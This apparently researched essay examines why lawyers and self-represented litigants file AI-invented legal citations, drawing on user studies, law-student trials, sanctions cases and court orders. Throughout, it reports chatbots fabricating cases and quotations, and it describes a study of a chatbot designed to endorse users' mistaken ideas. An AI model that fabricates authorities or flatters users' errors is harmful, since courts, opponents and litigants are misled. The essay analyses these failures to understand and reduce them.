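Experience with a tool might make up for missing knowledge, if people learn from its mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two-option questions about science, logic and probability. Students in a preliminary test got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing. Participants first answered alone, then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. The chatbot always argued for the right answer in some groups and for the wrong one in others.

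| After each conversation | Persuaded by an assistant that had always been right | Persuaded by an assistant that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answer | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not see it | 38% | 48% |

People soon stopped listening to the always-wrong assistant when they received feedback, but otherwise they could not tell the two assistants apart. The always-wrong one persuaded people slightly more often, though Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive.

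An expert might need less outside feedback, because knowing the answer to one question is enough to recognize a wrong reply. Jones and colleagues did not compare experts with novices, but one of their results suggests this. The assistants persuaded people of true claims more easily than false ones only when people had been very confident in their first answer. Confidence is only a rough measure of knowledge, especially on questions designed to mislead intuition.

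Lawyers often find out late, or never, whether a chatbot's answer was right. An opponent may not look up the citations, and the judge may decide the case on another ground. The lawyer may then take the silence as a sign that the chatbot was right.

People do not always check an AI's answers, even when they can. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person, along with a chatbot's answers, three of which were wrong. Participants could consult any website, and a browser extension recorded which ones they visited. Some checked every answer and others checked none. Their existing trust in chatbots predicted this better than anything about the answers did. This may be because few participants knew enough about forests or plant diversity to find a particular answer odd, so they relied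 on habit.

Participants who consulted another AI tool tended to be more accurate, but those who searched the web did not. This is only a correlation, and it is a poor guide for lawyers, who can check in a database whether a case exists. Participants also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm and friendly.

Agreement from a chatbot can be more harmful than friendliness. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students with basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two faulty models. The students used a chatbot designed to endorse their mistaken ideas for one model and a chatbot designed to correct those ideas for the other. With the first chatbot, they relied on unhelpful advice in 47% of interactions, compared with 3% with the second. They also kept more misconceptions and got worse results. Yet they rated the two chatbots as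 equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference.

The experiment shows that users can fail to suspect a wrong answer because it matches what they already believe. A lawyer who asks for cases supporting a weak argument is in a similar position, because a made-up case looks like what the lawyer hoped to find. The experiment had no expert group, so it does not show that knowledge would have protected the students.

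### What law students left in their finished work

For law, the best evidence comes from two trials with students. In the earlier one, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) gave some law students GPT-4 for realistic legal tasks and graded the work without knowing who had used it. The students worked much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

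Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, repeated the experiment with newer tools. One was Vincent AI, a legal research product that uses retrieval-augmented generation. The other was OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. According to Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, 127 students from Michigan and Minnesota each completed six tasks, such as writing a memo or analyzing a complaint. They did two tasks with each tool and two without AI, in a random arrangement. (That number comes from the 2025 working paper. Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* gives 137 for the version published in 2026.)

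Both tools improved the quality of work on four of the six tasks. The gains were mainly in clarity, organization and professionalism. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports only mixed evidence that either tool made the work more accurate. The researchers also counted the hallucinations left in the finished assignments. The counts below come from the working paper, as quoted in vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release from the company that then owned Vincent. The rates assume that all 127 students handed in every assignment.

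| Tool | Hallucinations left in finished work | Per 100 assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Vincent AI | 3 | 1.2 |
| No AI | 4 | 1.6 |
| o1-preview | 11 | 4.3 |

The press release says that Vincent hallucinated "even less" than the students, but the difference was only one hallucination, which is weak evidence. The result for o1-preview is more worrying, but also uncertain. If the students had been equally likely to leave a hallucination in their work with o1-preview and without AI, 15 hallucinations would split at least as unevenly as 11 to 4 about 12% of the time by chance. Some of the 11 were serious. Johnston notes in *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)* that o1-preview occasionally produced "entirely fabricated" cases and that Vincent did not.

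The trial measured the errors left after the students' checking, so three hallucinations could mean that Vincent made few errors or that the students removed many. All the participants were upper-level law students, so the trial also doesn't show whether first-year students would have left more errors in the work, or experienced litigators fewer.

According to the passage that vLex quotes, assignments written with AI were more concise and largely free of typos. But a supervising lawyer may use clumsy writing as a sign that a draft needs a closer look, and AI removes that sign even when the law is wrong. The Massachusetts attorney reviewed four memoranda only for style and grammar, which are what language models do best.

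### How much expertise helps

Expertise seems to reduce the harm from wrong AI advice without removing it. In the mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists were 60 percentage points less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong than when it was right. For very experienced radiologists, the gap was 37 points, about two-fifths smaller. In the tutoring study, wrong labels raised the error rate by 22 points for non-tutors and 14 for tutors, but the tutors' increase was smaller because they distrusted labels in general, including right ones. The law trials did not compare levels of expertise.

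The gap in court looks wider. Judging by a comparison of the American entries in Charlotin's database with federal civil plaintiffs, people without lawyers are roughly seven times as likely to appear in the database as people with lawyers. But legal knowledge probably explains only part of the difference, since lawyers also have better research tools and can lose their licenses.

None of these experiments tested practicing lawyers on their own cases, and few researchers seem to have tried. Dratsch's AI was simulated, and the language models tested, including GPT-4 and o1-preview, are far behind those of late 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which should reduce the harm. But in most of these experiments the AI was wrong at least a fifth of the time. We do not know how well experts would stay alert to a tool that is wrong once in several hundred answers, and they might well be less alert.

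Lawyers also have an advantage over radiologists because they can look up a citation, whereas no database gives the right score for a mammogram. Experts can still be swayed by bad suggestions, but this hardly matters for an invented case if they do the lookup. It matters much more when a real case does not quite support the argument, because the lawyer has to judge the opinion with the AI's confident summary already in mind.

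## Why people file citations they have not checked

Most invented cases would never reach a judge if the people filing them took a minute or two to look them up. Self-represented litigants may not know that they need to check or how to do it, but lawyers have the training and usually the tools, so their failure to check needs another explanation.

### What a check costs and what it saves

One way to compare the two groups is to treat checking as a decision about costs. Checking a citation is worthwhile when

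c < p × L

Here c is the cost of the check, p is the filer's estimate of the chance of an error, and L is the loss the filer expects from leaving an error in. L is smaller if the filer thinks nobody will notice the error.

In this invented example, a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour and a lookup takes two minutes, so c is $10. If someone discovers a fake case, the lawyer will lose $20,000 in penalties, unpaid work and departing clients. The lawyer thinks there is a 50% chance of discovery, so L is $10,000. The first row of the table shows the result if the lawyer also thinks one citation in a hundred is fake.

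| Situation | c | p | L | p × L | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary brief | $10 | 1% | $10,000 | $100 | Yes |
| Lawyer believes the tool cannot invent cases | $10 | 0.01% | $10,000 | $1 | No |
| Brief is due in minutes, so time is worth far more | $200 | 1% | $10,000 | $100 | No |
| Lawyer expects nobody to look the case up | $10 | 1% | $500 | $5 | No |
| Lawyer trusts the tool, but this case looks odd | $10 | 10% | $10,000 | $1,000 | Yes |

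Domain knowledge makes a lawyer more likely to suspect a citation when something looks odd, as Avianca's lawyers did. It also makes checking faster, because a lawyer knows where to look and can find the holding in an opinion fairly quickly, while someone without training might spend an hour and still be unsure.

With these figures, looking up a citation saves money on average whenever p is above 0.1%. Reading the decision to see whether it supports the argument might take 20 minutes and cost $100, so it saves money on average only when p is above 1%. A lawyer who reasoned this way would let more misrepresented cases through than invented ones.

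Few people make the calculation explicitly, but Karen Iovino's lawyer came close in the *Iovino Response to Show Cause Order* (2024), filed in a federal case in Virginia. The response argued that lawyers may choose how to validate a chatbot's answers "depending upon their assessment of the reasonable risks of error." The lawyer's sworn account, the *Iovino Declaration*, shows how that assessment can go wrong. Claude 3 Opus had given two real cases the wrong Westlaw numbers. When a Lexis add-in reported that it could not find them, the lawyer searched by name and confirmed that both cases existed, but overlooked the wrong numbers and left them in the filing.

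The comparison also counts only the filer's own losses. GPT-5.1 fabricated 6.57% of its American case citations, so checking them would clearly save the lawyer money. If a newer model invented American cases as rarely as Claude Fable 5.2 invented sections of Thai law, about once in 4,940, p × L would be about $2, and the lawyer would save money by never checking. But the opponent who searches for a missing case and the judge who has to write an order about it would still lose the same amount of time on each fake.

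### People without lawyers

Self-representation is common in the United States. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of the twenty million civil cases filed in state courts each year have at least one party without a lawyer. In federal civil cases, the share was 27% from 2000 to 2019. In New York eviction cases, 98% of tenants had no lawyer in 2013. Self-represented litigants' 60% share of Charlotin's American entries looks less extreme compared with these figures than it did compared with their share of federal plaintiffs.

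Many laypeople think there is almost no chance that a citation is fake because they have never heard that a chatbot can make up a case. They may also be more likely than lawyers to get a wrong answer from one. In one study that Lou and Shin describe, laypeople and lawyers wrote up claims from the same facts for a mock online court. Retired judges, who did not know who had written which, rated the laypeople's claims lower. A chatbot has to work from the same kind of account. For example, someone asking about the deadline for an appeal may not mention that the opponent is a federal agency, because they don't know that it matters. In another study, language models given prompts with a fact missing filled in the gap themselves and answered anyway 41.1% of the time.

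The reply is then hard to judge. If a tenant wrongly believes that a broken heater cancels the whole rent, and the chatbot agrees and supplies a case, nothing looks odd and p stays low. Lou and Shin conclude that the people whose prompts are most likely to produce errors are also the least able to detect them. This seems right, although most of their evidence about the models comes from tasks outside law. In their own small experiment, three models did worse on multiple-choice law exam questions after the questions were rewritten to resemble laypeople's writing.

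Checking citations also costs self-represented litigants more. They can look up most cases for free on CourtListener, but for reliable page numbers or a citator they need a paid subscription or a law library that offers one. *Who Checks the Citations?* therefore recommends wider public access to legal data, which would help these litigants and the software that checks citations.

CanLII, a nonprofit funded by Canada's law societies, publishes the country's court decisions free of charge and lists later decisions that cite them. Canadian courts also give each decision its own citation and number its paragraphs, so anyone can find a cited passage without a publisher's page numbers. But these free resources only help people who think to check. In the British Columbia case *Zhang v. Chen*, 2024 BCSC 285, a Vancouver lawyer had cited two decisions that ChatGPT invented. She could have searched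 for both on CanLII at no cost, but said she had no idea they could be wrong.

There is still a good argument that AI helps people without lawyers. Most of them cannot afford one, and a chatbot can explain a court form, suggest a defense they had not heard of, or turn a page of grievances into a readable letter. A North Carolina bankruptcy court recognized in *In re Bryant* (2025) that self-represented litigants stand to benefit most from AI's ability to widen access to justice. Lou and Shin object that the usual tests of AI on legal questions cannot support such claims, because their questions come from experts who have already picked out the relevant facts. That leaves the benefit unproven but doesn't rule it out. Their experiment compares messy questions with tidy ones, while a tenant facing eviction has to choose between a chatbot and no help. Nobody seems to have measured whether people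 without lawyers win more often with AI, or how many lose a sound claim because of a fake citation.

### Which lawyers got caught

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn used Charlotin's database to find out which lawyers file these citations. The sample covered 114 American cases, with rulings from June 2023 to October 7, 2025, in which a court or an opponent attributed errors in a lawyer's filing to AI. It excluded another 160 American cases involving people without lawyers. Some filings came from more than one firm, so the paper's table has 129 entries.

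| Size of firm | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26–100 | 4 | 3.1% |
| 101–700 | 5 | 3.9% |
| More than 1,000 | 2 | 1.6% |
| Government offices | 2 | 1.6% |

About 90% of the entries involve solo practices or small firms. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads, unreliable support staff, illness and caring for relatives, all of which are harder on a lawyer with no colleagues to share the work. In the model, c is therefore higher for these lawyers.

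But this does not show that small firms make the mistake more often. Most American law firms are small, as Pfefferkorn acknowledges, and the analysis does not compare the 90% with their share of all firms or court filings. Few firms have more than 1,000 lawyers, so two entries from firms that size might even be a lot. Pfefferkorn also had to guess at times whether a lawyer worked alone, and in some cases AI was only suspected of causing the errors. A large firm that finds a fake citation before anyone else does can correct it without a ruling, so the error may never enter the database.

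Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defendants' lawyers in 31%. Firm size may explain part of the difference, since individuals who sue companies often hire small firms while companies hire large ones.

### Lawyers who say they did not know

Ignorance is a common excuse. In the California appeal *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.*, a lawyer told the court he had not known that AI often fabricates legal sources, and so had not checked the quotations against more reliable ones (Oncidi, 2025). Aarons told Reuters much the same about the New Mexico murder appeal. In the model's terms, these lawyers put p near zero, and someone who does that will not check, however easy checking is.

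However, a lawyer facing a penalty has a reason to claim ignorance, because it sounds better than neglect. Ars Technica's *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* describes a New York lawyer who first said he had used Microsoft's Copilot without realizing it could generate fake cases. He then suggested that malware or an intruder on his computer was to blame, but returned to his first account after the lunch break. Ignorance also becomes a less believable excuse every year. In June 2023 few lawyers had heard of an invented case, but *Mata* has since become a standard warning in the profession.

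People who have encountered AI-invented cases seem to check AI output more. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 undergraduate law students. Those who had met invented cases several times rated how much they check AI output at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never met one. Meeting a fake may have taught the first group to check, or they may have found more fakes because they already checked more. The students were also rating their own habits, and probably overstated how much they check.

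### Trust in legal research tools

It is easier to understand why a filer would think a false citation unlikely when the tool comes from a legal publisher. Of the 34 cases in which Pfefferkorn could identify the tool, 18 involved some version of ChatGPT, but six involved AI tools from Westlaw and three involved tools from Lexis.

One example is *Hill v. Workday* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Katherine Cervantes, a fairly junior lawyer, used Westlaw's CoCounsel for the first time to help write part of a letter to the court about a dispute over evidence. The letter cited *South Pointe Wholesale v. Vilardi* as a May 2017 ruling from a New York federal court. A Kentucky federal court decided the real case of that name that September, and its docket and Westlaw numbers are different. Cervantes had told a paralegal to review the citations and had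 not looked at this one herself.

Cervantes first blamed a glitch in Westlaw's copying tool and later a copy-and-paste mistake. Judge Peter Kang considered it statistically improbable that a copying error had made every part of the citation wrong, and thought the citation looked like an AI hallucination. But he did not decide where it came from, so the case does not prove that CoCounsel invented it. The firm had Westlaw, and entering the citation number there would have exposed the error whatever its source.

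The head of the firm, Lenden Webb, had not read the letter either. According to the same court's second order in *Hill v. Workday* (2026), he explained that he had read the vendor's disclaimer about accuracy, but a sales representative had told him there was "no way" the program could produce hallucinations. He seems to have believed the more convenient of the company's two conflicting statements.

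Steven Howe had practiced law for 40 years when he filed two briefs in *United States v. Farris* (2026), a case in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit. His client was appealing an increase in his recommended sentence for leading others in drug trafficking. A staff member uploaded trial court documents to the AI tool CoCounsel, which drafted the main brief, and Howe worked on the draft for six hours. It contained three quotations that do not appear in their sources. It also said the court had reversed a similar decision in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. In the other case it relied on, *United States v. Anthony*, the defendant had conceded he was a leader, and the court ruled for him on an unrelated question about how to count participants.

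*Washington* and *Anthony* are real cases, so looking them up would have reassured Howe. He needed to read them, and a lawyer with his experience could have found the result in *Washington* within minutes. He spent six hours editing the brief, which suggests that he was willing to work on it, but he spent them adding to the draft without checking what was already there. He told the court that he was not familiar with the program.

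Lawyers can also be wrong about what a tool does. The commentator Markus Brinsa, in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, describes an outside lawyer for the insurer State Farm who filed nonexistent cases. She believed her legal AI platform was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations, but she was wrong on both counts. If she had been right, skipping her own lookup would have been much less risky.

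Lawyers sometimes run the same text through several programs. Law360's *Atty Sanctioned For 'Reckless' AI Use In DC FCA Case* reports that Glenn Ellis, a lawyer in a Washington, D.C., fraud case, suspected that two writing assistants, Grammarly and ProWritingAid, had put quotation marks around his paraphrases and that Lexis+ AI had failed to catch them. He later acknowledged that Lexis+ AI might have presented its own descriptions as quotations. If his first guess was right, a lawyer who runs a grammar program after checking every quotation has to check them all again.

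### Caution that wears off

Even people who know that AI makes things up may stop checking. Armin Alimardani, a law lecturer at the University of Wollongong in Australia, taught 72 students in an elective course how to use AI responsibly, including how to verify its answers. The students practiced in class and got feedback, then used AI to help write a report on self-driving vehicles. Twenty-eight of them agreed to let him study their work, according to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales.

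Completely invented sources were rare. More often, students cited a real source for a claim it did not contain. One student wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove up to nine in ten cars from urban areas. The source made this claim only about shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city. Another wrote that Caterpillar's driverless trucks had moved more than five billion tons of material in 2021–22. The source gave that figure but did not mention the period.

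Alimardani suggests that the cause is "verification drift." Users start out wary, but as they read more fluent and mostly accurate paragraphs, they become overconfident and feel less need to check. In the model's terms, p falls even though they have verified nothing.

The study is too small and indirect to establish this, though the idea is plausible and would explain how Howe could spend six hours with a draft without doubting it. The 28 students were volunteers from one course, there was no untrained group for comparison, and Alimardani inferred the drift from finished assignments without measuring anyone's trust over time. Some students may never have checked anything, or may have decided that checking would take too long.

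Alimardani's marking supports that last possibility. Alimardani missed several of the inaccuracies at first and found them only by spending several hours on each assignment, comparing every claim with its source. Alimardani, a lecturer in the subject, presumably knew far more than the students, but the errors were too plausible to look odd.

### Deadlines

Lawyers also say they had no time. In May 2026 Jason Greaves, a partner at Binnall Law Group, told a federal judge in California that he had used Claude to draft a motion because of "tight time constraints." The motion contained quotations that did not exist, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026). Liu, Stammbach and Henderson list three more cases from 2025 and 2026 in which lawyers said they had not checked carefully partly because they lacked time.

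A deadline is a good reason to draft with AI but a weaker reason to skip checking the citations. In *Davis v. Marion County*, an Indiana case that Judge Kang quotes, a lawyer said he "did not have time to carefully review" a paralegal's draft. The judge answered that checking the citations on Lexis would have taken only a few minutes. A lawyer without even that much time can still delete an unchecked citation in seconds.

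Lack of time is a better excuse for missing false quotations and misrepresented decisions, because finding them means opening every case. If reading each case takes 20 minutes, checking a brief with 20 citations takes almost seven hours. That may be more time than the AI saved. Alimardani argues that for some research tasks, using AI and then checking everything may be slower than traditional research.

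### When several people could have checked

Errors at large firms are hard to explain by ignorance or a lack of staff. On April 9, 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent Wall Street firm, filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later Andrew Dietderich, co-head of its restructuring group, apologized to the judge for errors that included AI hallucinations (Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination*, 2026). According to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*, the motion misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code, which the firm's restructuring lawyers use all the time. The list of errors ran to three pages (ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*).

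Sullivan & Cromwell had rules against filing unchecked citations. According to Mukunda's *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (2026), Dietderich wrote that the firm's lawyers had not followed its "comprehensive policies and training requirements," and a second review also missed the errors. The firm then checked its other filings in the case and found no more errors that it attributed to AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026).

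Another large firm had done this earlier. In February 2025 lawyers from Morgan & Morgan, which has more than 1,000 attorneys, admitted that an internal AI platform had invented cases in *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a lawsuit over a hoverboard. The judge could not find eight of the nine cases they cited, according to Law360's *Injury Attys Admit 'Embarrassment' Of AI-Hallucinated Cites* (2025). LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026), published on the trade site, reports that in Britain the international firm Pinsent Masons referred itself to the solicitors' regulator in May 2026 over similar errors.

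One likely cause is that each person expects someone else to have checked. Like trust in a machine, this expectation makes a reviewer less likely to catch fake citations. Suppose two reviewers would each catch 80% of fakes if they worked carefully. Together they would miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). But if the second relies on the first and catches only 20% of the remaining fakes, they will miss 16% (0.2 × 0.8), and the firm will still believe that two people have checked the brief.

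Several court records show lawyers relying on other people's work. Cervantes relied on a paralegal, and Webb relied on Cervantes, whom he had trained and worked with for seven years. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a 2025 Alabama case, a partner at a large firm with AI policies and training had his name on two motions with false citations. The judge wrote that the partner's apology came with an explanation of "how very little work he personally puts in" to make sure his team's motions are true. In Delaware, a local lawyer said the lawyers he was working with had sent him a brief with invented authorities at the last minute, though he accepted responsibility for it (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). The Sullivan & Cromwell letter does not explain why the second review failed, so that case may have had another cause.

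### Whether anyone will notice

A lawyer might also skip the check because the opponent and the judge seem unlikely to look. Direct evidence for this is scarce, since lawyers facing a penalty would not want to admit it. The closest evidence is a lawyer treating the errors as minor. In the New York case *LeTennier*, counsel argued that 90% of the citations were accurate, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. At that rate, a brief with 20 citations would contain two bad ones.

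Pfefferkorn found five lawyers who appeared in more than one case. One appeared in four within 30 days, although some of those filings may date from before the first ruling. This repetition suggests that a low L is not the main cause, because getting caught should have raised it.

That explanation fits *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a federal trademark case, less well. Opposing lawyers told the court that a brief contained 13 fake citations and eight real cases with invented quotations, and the judge ordered the lawyer responsible to explain why he should not be sanctioned. According to NYSBA, he included false citations in his response to that order, and again in a new brief. By then he knew that his research methods produced fakes and that the opponent and the judge were looking for them. Both p and L were plainly high, so he was probably not weighing the effort of checking against the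 risk.

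## How invented citations are caught in court, and how some get through

The opposing lawyer, the judge or the judge's law clerks can catch an invented citation after it is filed, and so can the judges on any appeal. All of them know how to look up a case, and the opponent gains by exposing a false one. When someone asks a chatbot about a medicine or a pension, the answer rarely gets this kind of check before the person acts on it, because nobody else has a reason to prove it wrong.

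### The opposing lawyer

The opposing lawyers often have the best chance of noticing an odd case because they have just researched the same question for the other side, as Avianca's lawyers had. At the $300 an hour assumed earlier, looking up 20 citations costs the client $200, and reading all 20 decisions costs $2,000. Finding a fake can bring in much more than that. Bloomberg Government reports that an Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered fake citations in their filing.

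Finding one invented citation often leads to finding more. In a New York foreclosure appeal that NYSBA describes, the plaintiff's lawyers found six nonexistent cases in the opening brief. The defendant's lawyer responded with papers that cited more, bringing the total to 23. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a federal case in which the plaintiff's lawyers filed several notices correcting their errors. The defendant objected that they had not fixed everything it had pointed out and asked for sanctions under Rule 11. Under that federal rule, whoever signs a filing certifies that its legal claims rest on a reasonable inquiry. The court agreed that sanctions were appropriate.

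But opposing lawyers may see no need to check citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), Sylvia Noland appealed to the California Court of Appeal after a judge rejected her employment claims without a trial. Of the 23 case quotations in her lawyer's opening brief, 21 were fabricated, although most of the cases were real. The defendants' lawyers answered her arguments on the merits and apparently learned of the fabrications only when the court demanded an explanation.

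One of her arguments shows how this could happen. Noland said that a California statute barred the defendants from asking a second time for a ruling without a trial, and her brief quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* on the statute's purpose, though *Schimmel* never mentions the statute. But the California Supreme Court had already held, in *Le Francois v. Goel* (2005), that the statute does not limit a judge's own power to reconsider such a request. A lawyer who knew *Le Francois* could have defeated the argument without opening *Schimmel*, so a lawyer who knows the law well can see less need to read the other side's cases.

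The court fined Noland's lawyer $10,000 but awarded the defendants nothing for their lawyers' time, because the defendants had not alerted it to the fabrications or documented their costs. According to Bloomberg Law's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer’s Duty* (2025), the decision makes detection "a form of financial self-defense." That fairly describes the incentive, but the court did not say that lawyers have a duty to check their opponents' citations.

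In another California appeal a few months later, opposing counsel did notice fabricated quotations and asked the court to strike the brief. According to Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025), the judges ordered the lawyer who signed the brief to pay $7,500. They did not need to decide whether AI had written the quotations, because the lawyer was responsible for them either way.

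Some judges now ask lawyers why they didn't point out fabricated citations in the other side's filings. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a New York appeal in which the judges, preparing for oral argument, noticed at least three apparently fictitious cases in a brief and ten others that misrepresented the law. Judge Hector LaSalle asked the opposing lawyer why the errors had not come up earlier. *Obligation to cite check the cases cited by the other side* quotes a judge in an arbitration dispute who found a similar silence "troubling" and wrote that the court should not be "the last line of defense."

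### A judge who was almost persuaded

Judges have many cases and cannot study each one as closely as the lawyers do. Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo, whose docket in Laredo, Texas, is one of the busiest in the United States, wrote that there were "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations," according to Bloomberg Government. The brief before her cited only one real case, which opposing counsel had supplied.

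Nobody usually puts a price on a judge's time, but *Lacey v. State Farm* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025) gives a figure. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master, a paid outsider who handles part of a case. He had to decide whether the insurer State Farm could withhold internal documents from Jacquelyn Lacey, who was suing it.

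Wilner received a ten-page brief from Lacey's lawyers around noon on April 14, 2025. Its authorities left him "persuaded (or at least intrigued)," he later wrote, so he went to Westlaw to read more. A long quotation that strongly supported Lacey was not in the decision it supposedly came from. He could not find another case, *Booth v. Allstate*, by citation or name. Wilner was an experienced judge, but he does not say that anything in the brief had seemed wrong before he looked up the cases.

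At about 4 p.m., Wilner asked the lawyers to check both citations, and two hours later they sent a new version without them. In place of *Booth*, they cited an Arizona decision for the same sentence about how "California courts" treat such claims. He learned about the other errors only after he ordered one of the senior lawyers to review every citation and quotation personally. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and his first reading had caught two of them. The new version still contained about half a dozen errors.

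State Farm's lawyers could not catch the errors first because both sides had filed their briefs at the same time. Wilner acknowledged that the false citations were close to the real law, so a reader who knew the subject would have found little to doubt in the argument. Lacey's law firms had to pay Wilner's fees for dealing with the problem, about $26,100. State Farm's lawyers said their own brief and the sanctions hearing cost nearly $25,000, and Wilner awarded them $5,000.

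### Invented cases on both sides

Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, sued the City of Aberdeen, Mississippi, over unpaid legal fees. In November 2025 the City's lawyers cited an invented 1971 case in a brief asking for judgment without a trial. Withers's lawyers cited two other invented cases in their response. After the judge ordered the City's lawyers to pay Withers's legal costs themselves, they cited three more invented cases in a brief disputing the bill.

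Judge Sharion Aycock could not find the six cases. In December the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi (2025) told the City's lawyers to come to a hearing with two copies of each case they had cited, which is impossible for a case that does not exist. Lawyers on both sides then admitted that they had taken the cases from AI tools without checking them.

The three cases in the City's second brief supposedly came from Aycock's court. The docket number of one, *Buckner v. Walker*, includes the letters "SA," which also appear in the number of Withers's case and are presumably Aycock's initials. If so, the brief attributed to her a ruling she had never made. She does not say whether this made her suspicious, but she was more likely than most readers to notice it.

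According to the sanctions order in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, 2026), all four lawyers learned from the judge that their own filings cited invented cases. The order does not mention either side complaining about the other's citations. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who wrote the briefs and a local lawyer who signed them without reviewing them, so the local lawyers did not catch the invented cases either.

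Aycock also missed some errors. After Aycock's December order, Withers's local lawyer, Shauncey Ridgeway, had every citation in their side's filings checked. The review found a false quotation, several misrepresentations of the law and a second filing that cited one of the invented cases. Aycock had listed none of these errors. She could not rule on the City's request for judgment, and she canceled the trial set for March 2026.

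### A court order that repeated the prosecutor's citations

In many American courts, the winning side drafts the order and the judge edits and signs it. This saves the judge time, but if nobody checks the draft, any invented citations in it become part of the court's ruling.

That happened to Hannah Payne, who was serving life plus 13 years for murder and other crimes and had asked for a new trial. According to the Supreme Court of Georgia's *Payne v. State* (2026), the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI to draft the briefs opposing Payne's request and a proposed order denying it, and did not verify the citations. The order the trial court issued on September 12, 2025, cited nonexistent cases and misrepresented others. Law & Crime reports that Leslie's draft had 37 pages and the final order 33, so somebody had evidently edited the text without removing the bad citations.

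The justices questioned Leslie about the citations at oral argument in March 2026. She said she did not believe they had been in her draft. Two days later the court listed nine bad citations in the trial court's order and demanded an explanation. Leslie admitted using AI and identified twelve more cases in her trial court briefs that did not support her points. She also withdrew nine authorities from her brief to the Supreme Court.

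The justices then found at least one more, *Hamm v. State*. The trial court's order cited both *Hamm* and one of Leslie's twelve, *Bryant v. State*, which brought its total to at least eleven bad citations, two more than the justices had first listed. The opinion does not say whether Payne's lawyers had noticed any of them.

The court vacated the order and told the trial court to write a new one without a draft from either side. It also urged trial judges to review proposed orders carefully, since AI may have written them. The justices did not decide whether Payne should get a new trial, so she has to wait for the trial court to rule again.

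Belanger (2025), in *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, reports that in June 2025 a Georgia appeals panel had already vacated what appears to be the first known ruling in favor of someone relying on fake AI-generated cases. AI use was only suspected in that case, whereas Leslie admitted it.

### Invented cases from the people deciding

Sometimes the invented citations seem to come from the person deciding the case. Neither side can then object before the decision, because neither has seen them.

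In August 2024 a company law tribunal in Mumbai opened insolvency proceedings against Essel Infraprojects. The tribunal relied on six precedents, and an appellate tribunal repeated all six when it upheld the order in September 2025. Pooja Ramesh Singh, a suspended director of the company, appealed to India's Supreme Court, where her lawyer alleged that the precedents were fake.

In the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), the judges confirmed the allegation by checking the six citations themselves. Three did not exist. Two belonged to real decisions, but those decisions did not contain the paragraphs the tribunal had quoted. The last had the wrong case name and another nonexistent paragraph. The court set aside both tribunals' orders on July 2, 2026.

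The origin of the citations is less certain. The bank said in an affidavit that its lawyers had not cited the cases and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The court reported this claim but did not examine it further. It explained that courts "implicitly trust lawyers" who cite precedents, but if the bank is right, the appellate tribunal had trusted another tribunal's research instead of a lawyer's.

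For almost ten months, a search for *Sarbjit Singh v. Union Bank of India*, one of the invented cases, could have led to a genuine appellate judgment that cited it. In the benchmark test, GPT-5 confirmed some citations by finding judgments that cited the same cases, which is unsafe once courts start repeating invented ones.

Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents* (2026) reports that, in a separate Indian case, a trial court in Andhra Pradesh relied on four fabricated judgments in an order, and that the Supreme Court took up the issue in February 2026. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing “AI-Generated Fake Judgments”, Terms It Misconduct* (2026) says that the judgments did not exist but describes their AI origin only as alleged.

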